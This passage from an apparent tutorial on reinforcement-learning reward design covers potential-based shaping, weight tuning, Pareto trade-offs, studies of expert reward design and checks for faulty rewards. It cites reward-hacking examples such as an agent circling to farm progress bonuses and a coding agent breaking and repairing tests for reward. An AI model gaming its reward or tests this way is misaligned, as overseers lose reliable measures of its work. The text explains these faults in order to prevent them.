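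OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, having people evaluate its runs, or training it on many similar games to infer what such games usually reward. It warned that the last method could carry over a mistake, such as a small penalty for leaving the road in a setting where doing so is very dangerous. Training on demonstrations and human feedback has since become routine for language models. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) proposed optimising the proxy reward while staying close to a reference behaviour. In the boat-racing game, the reference could be how people race, which is very different from circling a lagoon endlessly.

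### Bonuses for progress

Shaping can produce the same circling even when the designer has the right goal in mind. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over is unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

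Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, about half of each lap brings it closer, by roughly 60 metres in total, so each lap earns about 60. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

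Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, place the bicycle on a row of positions. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Going one step forward and one step back therefore gives a net reward of 1, so the agent can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal, as in Knox's gridworld.

The obvious fix is to subtract 3 for each step back. Going forward and then back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. This works because the total bonus now depends on how far along the row the bicycle is, so the agent loses the bonus for a forward step when it steps back.

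### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives a number to every state. It might be higher for states closer to the goal. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

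The proof follows from adding up the extra rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

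γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends a run, the first part is zero when the run ends. In a run that never ends, it shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. Without discounting, the result also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

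Without discounting, an agent that loops back to its starting state earns a total shaping reward of Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. With discounting, a single loop can appear to produce a small gain. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99 and the agent is 10 steps away. A step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and a step back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. After discounting the second step, the loop earns about 0.20. But the loop also causes a two-step delay in the 10 points of shaping reward the agent can still earn on the way to the goal. The delay reduces their value to 9.80, so the total is 10 with or without the loop.

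The requirement that Φ be zero at end states is easy to miss. Suppose the delivery robot starts 15 steps from the door, Φ is minus its distance from the door, and a fall into a stairwell one step from the door ends the run. If the designer leaves Φ at −1 in the stairwell, a robot that falls keeps 14 points for progress. Setting Φ to zero at every ending gives all runs the same 15 points, so only the original reward distinguishes a delivery from a fall.

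The same condition explains why a per-step penalty can change the behaviour a reward favours. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 100 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0, the shaping reward is −1 on every ordinary step and −100 on the step that ends the run. A designer who only subtracts 1 per step leaves out the −100, so the agent has a reason to end the run early.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward without this form, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Another kind of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that it is.

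### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any Φ, including useless ones. The ideal Φ is the best return achievable from each state, because it turns a distant reward into immediate feedback. Consider the delivery robot on the 20-step corridor, with 10 for delivery, −0.1 per step and no discounting. When the robot is d steps from the door, the best achievable return is 10 − 0.1d. If Φ has this value, each step towards the door gets −0.1 from the original reward and 0.1 from the shaping, for a total of 0. Each step away gets −0.2. On the last step, the robot gets 9.9 from the original reward and loses the same amount in shaping. The robot can find the best route by avoiding any step with a negative total, without connecting a wrong step to a delivery many steps later.

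A designer who knew the best return from every state would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Klassen describes two examples from Ng and colleagues. In a gridworld where each move costs 1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time (and in a random direction otherwise), the estimate is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second gridworld, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With n of these five subgoals complete, the estimate is

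Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps in the whole trip. If t is 40, collecting the third flag raises Φ from −20 to −12, so the agent earns 8. It cannot collect this bonus twice, because the state records which flags it already has.

The same method works for subgoals in other tasks. A coding agent that earns 0.1 each time a failing test passes could keep collecting reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If Φ is 0.1 times the number of tests that currently pass, the agent loses as much reward for breaking a test as it gains for repairing one.

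But potential-based shaping can help only when the training algorithm gives separate credit to individual steps. The version of GRPO described earlier uses only the total reward for each attempt. Shaping adds the same constant to the total for every attempt that starts from the same prompt, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group average. If the designer instead lets the agent keep the 0.1 for each test that passes at the end, GRPO has a signal to learn from, but this gives partial credit for incomplete solutions and can change which behaviour is optimal.

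### What the guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the faults of the original reward along with its merits. If the boat's reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains optimal even after adding a potential for progress around the course. Such shaping is useful only when the original reward already expresses what the designer wants.

The guarantee also concerns which policies are best, and a real learner may never reach them. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows how the choice of Φ affects learning. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experience, the two update their tables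 identically. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as in almost all common methods. For such learners, shaping with a potential is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess about how good each state is.

A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when the task is to reach a goal, starting with Q-values that are too low can make the time needed to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the Q-values start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to untried ones. A potential can also steer the agent in the wrong direction. If the office is behind a wall, a potential based on straight-line distance encourages the robot to press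 up against the wall. The optimal policy is still to go around by the corridor, but the robot may spend most of its training learning to do so.

Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store a separate value for each state and action. Knox warns that people often overlook this assumption when they rely on potential-based shaping. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so a change meant for one state also affects others. Shaping still preserves the ranking of policies by return, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on the learner, but that ranking doesn't determine which policy the network learns.

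### Training on a different reward from the task metric

Because real learners have limits, the best reward to train on is not always the task metric. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function for a given learner as the one that gives it the highest average score on the task metric across a range of environments. A different algorithm or longer training can therefore change which reward function is optimal.

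Some of the reward functions tested in Hungry Thirsty followed the task metric closely. The simplest gave a positive reward for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Others used any two values, one for steps without hunger and one for the rest. The remaining functions could also take thirst into account. Over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, the simplest functions did very badly, and many that took thirst into account beat the best of those that did not.

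The simplest kind of reward fails only because of how the agents learn. All lifetimes in this experiment are equally long, so rewards of 0 and 1 favour the same behaviour as rewards of −0.05 and 0.95. But the agents started with Q-values close to zero. A reward of −0.05 for being hungry soon makes every action that fails to bring food look worse than untried actions, which pushes the agent to explore, whereas a reward of 0 makes failed actions look no worse than untried ones. Singh and colleagues suggest this as the probable explanation, and it fits Wiewiora's point about initial guesses.

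The best reward function they found was:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

The agent gets a slightly better reward for being hungry but not thirsty than for being both, although thirst is not part of the task metric. This gives it some credit for drinking long before it reaches the food. The bonus is not potential-based, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but comparing returns shows that the agent still does better by going for food than by staying at the water. Standing at the water earns −0.01 a step, while the round trip to food nine steps away earns about 0.17 a step under the same simplifying assumptions as before. The expert whose reward favoured drinking forever also gave credit for being hungry but not thirsty,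 but gave far too much.

In a second experiment, the best reward function departed further from the task metric. The agent lived in a gridworld with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box, and an open box closed again with probability 0.1 on each step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not score during that time. Singh and colleagues searched more than 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, along with positive rewards for not being hungry. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes before any food appeared. When food arrived, they started eating at close to their full rate, while agents with rewards based only on hunger still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

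These results do not overturn the textbook advice. The Q-learning algorithm used in both experiments converges on an optimal policy if it has unlimited time, so the odd-looking rewards help because lifetimes are short and exploration is limited. Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying thousands of candidates in tiny environments and scoring each one on the task metric, so the designer still had to know exactly what counted as success. But the experiments do show that a reward can express the goal perfectly and still be a poor choice for training.

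Knox's recommendation allows for both concerns. The developer first writes a reward function for the outcome alone, then adds shaping as a separate function if learning is too slow. Most projects mix the shaping into a single reward function, and 13 of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used shaping. With separate functions, the developer can give each its own discount factor, or gradually reduce the shaping to zero so that training finishes on the outcome reward. The developer can also plot both returns during training, which makes faults easier to see. For the cyclist, the shaped return would have risen with every lap while the return for reaching the goal stayed at zero.

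## Setting and tuning reward weights by hand

Once the designer has chosen the reward terms, each one needs a weight. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in problems of this kind. Part of their appeal is that, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the designer can add the terms up in advance and then use any standard training algorithm.

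### Weights as exchange rates

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio sets how much of one outcome offsets another. The delivery robot gets 10 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and −0.1 for each step, so one collision lowers its total reward as much as 50 steps do, and one delivery offsets two collisions. If the owner would never want the robot to run into someone to save 51 steps, the collision penalty is too small.

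*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the weights are easy to set. A mining company chooses where to dig, and each plan yields different amounts of each mineral. The weights are the market prices per kilo, so the weighted sum is the money the plan earns. Most reward terms, such as one for not bumping into people, have no market price to use as a weight.

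Exchange rates also depend on units. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on distance has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. Similarly, a per-step penalty adds up faster when the agent acts more often. At ten actions a second, the delivery robot's penalty for a collision equals its penalty for five seconds of delay. If an engineer upgrades the robot to 20 actions a second and leaves the weights alone, the collision penalty equals only two and a half seconds of delay.

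Weights of equal size can therefore have very unequal effects. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) list the default weights for agents that race against opponents in the video game Gran Turismo 7, including 0.5 for overtaking and −0.5 for collisions. The overtaking term is the distance the agent gains on nearby cars, while the collision term is the square of the difference in speed between the two cars. Suppose the units are metres and metres per second. A collision at a difference of 2 metres per second then subtracts 2 points, which the agent can earn back by gaining 4 metres on one opponent. At 20 metres per second, the penalty is 200 points, equivalent to gaining 400 metres. If the programmers had measured speed in kilometres per hour, the same weight of −0.5 would have made every collision penalty about 13 times as large.

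Even a designer who understands the exchange rates can't easily predict what a change in weights will do. The lobby route saves the delivery robot 10 steps, worth 1 point, but causes one collision. The robot therefore takes the corridor whenever the collision penalty is more than 1 point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 doesn't change the route, but lowering it from 1.1 to 0.9 does. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant, where an engineer can't double the average output simply by doubling the weight on output.

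Hayes and colleagues call the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward a "semi-blind manual process". The designer stops at the first acceptable behaviour and never learns how much better other weights would have been. They also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to other people. For example, a government should decide how much flood risk to accept in exchange for more hydroelectric power, but in practice whoever sets the weights decides. Roijers and colleagues add that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing between actual options. They therefore recommend computing a range of good policies first and letting the users pick one.

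Adding the reward terms into a single total also hides information that would help with tuning. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has knocked over a vase. If the robot tracks only the total, it can report that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451, but the owner learns almost nothing from that number. If it tracks each term separately, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated that risk or the weight on bumping into the dog is too high.

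### A policy that no weights select

Some trade-offs are out of reach for any weighted sum. Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies, which score as follows on speed and safety:

- fast: 10 for speed and 0 for safety
- balanced: 4 for speed and 4 for safety
- careful: 0 for speed and 10 for safety

Many owners would choose the balanced policy, since the other two fail completely on one count. The designer gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w:

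| Weight on speed | Fast | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | **8.0** |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **6.0** |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 | **5.1** |
| 0.51 | **5.1** | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.80 | **8.0** | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The balanced policy scores 4 whatever the weight on speed, w. The fast policy scores 10w and the careful one 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more, so no value of w makes the balanced policy optimal. As w passes 0.5, the optimal policy jumps from fully careful to fully fast. A designer who tunes by trial and error will see a robot that is too slow, raise w a little, see a robot that is recklessly fast, and wrongly conclude that the right value lies in between.

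The general result is easiest to see on a graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other. A weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the shape formed by joining the best policies with straight lines. The line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and the balanced policy lies below it. If the balanced policy had scored 6 on both, it would have been above the line, and any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

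The balanced policy is still a reasonable choice among the three because it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other available policy is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when a policy must choose its actions without randomness. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who faces this kind of choice and prefers a site with a little of two minerals because it would partly satisfy two groups of clients. If the site has little enough of both minerals, no pair of prices makes it the best choice, so an owner who still prefers it must be judging by something other than a weighted sum.

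### Randomised policies and non-linear rewards

If the robot can choose between policies at random, it can do better on average than the balanced policy. If it tosses a coin each morning to pick the fast or the careful policy, it averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety. Qiu and colleagues prove that once randomised policies are allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights.

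But the weights may not single out the policy the designer wants. At equal weights, the fast policy, the careful policy and every random mixture of the two score exactly 5, so training could end with any of them. At any other weights, it should end with either the fast policy or the careful one. Xu analysed this kind of tie, where a tiny change in reward switches the whole policy. Qiu and colleagues therefore conclude that weighted sums give the designer poor control even when they can reach every Pareto-optimal policy in theory.

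Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on whether people care about the average or about each run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes thousands of videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can judge its system by average speed and power use. The patient gets one outcome, and if it is bad, a good average over other patients does not help. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate in any case. A robot that is reckless every other day has the same problem.

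A non-linear measure can express a preference for balance. Suppose the owner values a policy by the lower of its two scores. If the owner applies this rule to each day separately, the fast and careful policies are both worth 0, so the coin toss between them is also worth 0, and the balanced policy is best at 4. If the owner first averages each score over many days and then takes the lower average, the coin toss is worth 5 and beats the balanced policy. With a weighted sum, the order of averaging and combining makes no difference, so designers used to weighted sums can easily overlook that order.

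Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation. For each objective, the designer takes the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's score and multiplies it by a weight. Training then tries to minimise the largest weighted gap. In the example, the best achievable score is 10 for both speed and safety. At equal weights, the fast and careful policies each have a largest weighted gap of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the balanced policy's is 0.5 × 6 = 3. The balanced policy is best for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625. If the robot may randomise, the weights determine the mixture. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, the best policy is to be fast on 70% of days and careful on 30%.

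Measures like these are harder to train on because the value of a run is no longer a sum of rewards for individual steps. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the value is again the lower of two totals. An agent can take either 4 points on each objective or 0 on the first and 5 on the second. If it already has 3 points on each, it should take the 4 and 4, which brings its lower total to 7. If it has 5 and 0, it should take the 0 and 5, which brings both totals to 5. The right action depends on what the agent has earned so far, which standard algorithms ignore unless the designer adds it to the state.

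Learning from samples is also harder, because applying a non-linear function to a noisy estimate of the average introduces a systematic error. Concave measures favour balance and can express fairness or caution about risk, but earlier policy-gradient methods needed far more data for them than for ordinary rewards. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that removes this disadvantage in theory, so that halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, as it does with a single ordinary reward.

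Non-linearity within a single step does not cause this trouble. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. The designer can calculate the risk from the force at each step and use it as an ordinary reward term. The squared speed difference in Gran Turismo 7 is roughly this kind of term. Some problems need several kinds of non-linearity at once. A toxic substance can harm workers through one large dose, the total over a month, or years of low exposure, and Mertens and colleagues argue that no existing method accounts for all three.

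Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single reward number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replied that agents need several separate rewards. Much of the dispute is about practicality. Roijers and colleagues explain that a designer can convert a non-linear goal into an ordinary reward by recording past rewards in the state, but the number of states may then become too large to handle. If behaviour keeps flipping between two extremes during hand-tuning, the right weights may not exist, and changing the form of the reward will help more than further tuning.

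### How experts tune rewards in practice

Most reward designers work by trial and error. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The designer edits the reward until one algorithm, with one set of settings, performs well. Booth and colleagues asked whether such a reward would still work if the algorithm or its settings changed.

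They ran their experiments in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Each of the four rewards could take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed the reward functions that obviously favour drinking forever, which left 5,196. For each, they trained ten agents with Q-learning for 2,000 runs, and they ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the two rankings.

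The comparison used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

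Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that a reward function that beats another under the first setting has only about a 56% chance of beating it under the second.

Booth and colleagues also tested 107 reward functions written by experts, using Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. Only one pair, PPO and A2C, did best with the same reward function, which was the plain task metric.

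In the most extreme case, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over training, out of a possible million, while A2C agents with the same reward function averaged 107. Picking the most extreme case out of many exaggerates the gap, and it shrank when Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new results put DDQN's average between about 95,000 and 183,000 and A2C's below about 59,000, so the difference was real. The low values of tau probably also exaggerate how much the rankings differ, because an average over ten agents is noisy, and noise makes any two rankings look less alike.

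In the second part of the research, 30 people each spent an hour choosing a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. To take part, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. They could train as many agents as time allowed, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check whether each submitted reward function favoured the right behaviour in all 12 arrangements of food and water. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions did, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, so more than half of the experts had submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid, where only four succeeded. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and switched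 to a 4×4 grid, where 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

The usual cause was how participants thought about reward. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a matching number, including the expert whose reward favoured drinking forever. One said of a middling state, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of these warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant, the expert who chose rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, had given that state 0.5.

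Nearly all the experts (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the plain metric. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and many made things worse by continuing to edit. Booth and colleagues checked this for the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy arrangements. They trained agents on all of these participants' functions with standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt beat the final choice by at least 20,000 steps with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a function that averaged 138,092 steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031. The rejected function's rewards ranged from −0.1 to 1 and the submitted one's from −5 to 100, so the larger scale may have disrupted the neural network's training. The submitted function may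 still have suited the participant's own algorithm, in which case it was overfit to that algorithm.

The evidence comes from one small gridworld. The participants were seven undergraduates, 22 graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher, and they had only an hour. Experienced engineers with several weeks might do better. On the other hand, the participants had only four rewards to set and knew the exact task metric, which designers of real systems often lack.

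### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani and colleagues ran a similar test with more experienced people and a harder task. All 11 participants used reinforcement learning in research or industry and had a master's degree or a doctorate. The task was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight terms: changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact; use of the side engines and the main engine; crashing; and landing safely. The standard weights differ greatly, so giving every term the same weight does not work.

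Participants first watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair a domain expert preferred. They then adjusted the eight weights to match the expert's preferences. After each change, they saw the return their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw an alignment score between −1 and 1, which measures how well the reward function's ranking of the clips agrees with the expert's. Participants could not train an agent during the session because training takes too long. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the agents touched down on the pad.

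The average success rate was 0.63 with the alignment score as feedback and 0.20 without it. Participants who saw the score also reported about 30% less mental workload. Both groups made many adjustments, averaging 44 with the score and 50 without.

The sample is too small to say how large the benefit is. The average of 0.20 comes from five participants, one whose agents landed on the pad 99% of the time and four whose agents never did. If one more of them had succeeded as often, the average would have doubled. In the group that saw the score, three participants had success rates of 99% or more, and the others had 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), in a test for a difference in one direction.

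The individual weights show how hard the task is. Here are two participants who chose almost the same numbers:

| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Increase in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Increase in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Gain in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
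| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Alignment score** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landing success** | 0% | 100% |

The engine penalties may explain the difference. A safe landing adds 10 points, and the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it fires the main engine, so firing it for 200 steps loses 20 points. That equals the difference between landing safely and crashing, so Participant A's reward could favour a quick crash over a slow, careful landing. Nobody trained agents on weights between these two sets, so the tilt penalty could also be responsible.

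Three other participants gave a term the wrong sign. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded it for crashing. None of their agents ever landed on the pad. These three had the lowest alignment scores, between 0.24 and 0.42, so the score is useful for detecting gross errors. It is less useful for comparing decent reward functions. Participant A had a higher score than participant B, and a participant who gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for any other term had a score of 0.73 and a success rate of 17%.

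### Where hand-tuning has worked

The standard Lunar Lander reward, whose weights are also set by hand, produced agents that landed on the pad every time in the tests by Muslimani and colleagues. Hand-tuned rewards have also worked in much harder tasks. One of the best-documented cases is Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that beat some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe its development in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

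For solo driving, Sophy's reward was its progress along the track minus penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall and losing grip on the road. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* defines progress as the distance covered along the centre line in each tenth of a second. The penalties keep the agent from exploiting loopholes such as cutting corners, and they can also make it faster. Without the penalty for leaving the course, Sophy stayed within the course limits on 90% of laps instead of 98%, and its laps were about 0.6 seconds slower.

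Rewarding progress is a form of shaping, since the real aim is a short lap time. The textbook alternative is to give a fixed penalty for every step until the lap is over. The team tried this, and the agent did not learn to complete the track, according to the first manuscript, which a referee quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*.

Racing against other cars required more reward terms, which the team added as it saw faults. With the progress reward alone, Sophy learned to follow a fast opponent instead of overtaking, because it could collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. So the team added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground. The equal penalty keeps Sophy from collecting extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car, as the cyclist did by riding in circles.

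Racing etiquette was the hardest part of the reward to design. Racing rules allow some contact between cars and punish other contact, and human stewards decide each case in context. The game signals only that a collision has happened, not who was at fault. Wurman and colleagues tried several ways of assigning blame so that they could penalise only the driver at fault. Stewards and test drivers judged that the more accurately the team tried to model blame, the more aggressively the agents drove. The team eventually penalised Sophy for every collision, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable. This deliberately cruder approach worked better because it left less room for unpenalised contact that a steward would have punished.

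In time trials, Sophy beat the best laps of three top players by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. In a later three-race event, four Sophy cars scored 104 points, and four of the world's best drivers scored 52.

Simulation made this kind of tuning practical. The team trained Sophy on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars at once. Sophy was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, but took at least nine more days and over 45,000 hours of driving to reach its best times. Crashes in simulation cost nothing, but one referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* doubted that anyone could train real cars this way, since it would be too slow and the crashes too expensive.

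The team also had a clear task metric that did not depend on the reward. Lap times and race results showed whether a new version was better, and records from more than 17,700 players showed how it compared with humans. Wurman and colleagues could remove one reward term at a time and measure the effect. They had no such metric for good manners, where their first attempts failed, so people had to watch the races and judge.

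Besides designing the reward, the team had to choose a mixture of opponents, because Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers and lost its competitive edge when it trained against aggressive ones. The referee who doubted that anyone could train real cars this way also objected that the success took "plenty of human guidance", from the design of the reward to the choice of the final policy. Another referee pointed out that in one race, three Sophy cars fought one another for position and fell behind the rest, whereas an experienced driver would have followed the car in front until the group had caught up. The referee blamed the passing reward, which was based on ground gained over too short a period.

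Engineers can also stop tuning a reward too early because the results seem good enough. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, a part that connects an engine to a load and should engage quickly and smoothly. In the first, engineers combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. The second study compared several ways of combining them, with different parameters for each, and found better policies than the first.

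## Testing a reward function

The Gran Turismo team could judge each reward by the lap times of the agents it produced, but every such test took days of training. Some tests need only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues describe eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. For ten of the papers they reconstructed the reward in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. A designer can go through the checks in order:

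1. Look for terms that encourage particular behaviour instead of measuring outcomes. Move them into a separate shaping function, and use a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping.
2. Take two runs that almost everybody would rank the same way, and check that the better one has the higher return.
3. Calculate how much risk of failure the reward tolerates, and compare it with the risk people tolerate.
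4. If a trained agent does something odd, check whether the reward encourages it.
5. Look for outcomes that matter but have no term.
6. Look for two terms that measure the same outcome.
7. Ask whether anybody tuned the reward to make a particular agent perform better.
8. Write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

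In the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, cars earned rewards for behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. This behaviour is sometimes bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight described its shaping separately from the rest of the reward.

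For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. Crashing had the higher return in seven of the nine papers for which they could estimate both returns. This mistake is easy to make. If a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, and staying parked earns 0.

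The same check can expose subtler faults. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both an expected return of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

A reward for progress with no term for comfort may produce harsh acceleration, and separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count damage to the car twice. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider this method appropriate only for shaping or when watching an agent changes the designer's view of what counts as success. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and ending conditions.

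Some of these faults have persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers still set collision penalties by hand, and that the usual formulas give a near miss the same score as safe driving.

### Indifference points

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 100 for reaching the destination and −50 for a collision, along with other terms for smoothness and distance. Consider only those two numbers, with 0 for staying parked and a trip of 10 km. The reward passes the second check, since −50 is less than 0. But a car that sets out has some probability p of arriving and 1 − p of crashing. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

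100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. At this *indifference point*, the car crashes twice for every trip it completes. If crashes happen halfway, it covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km for every two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that does better by driving than by staying parked.

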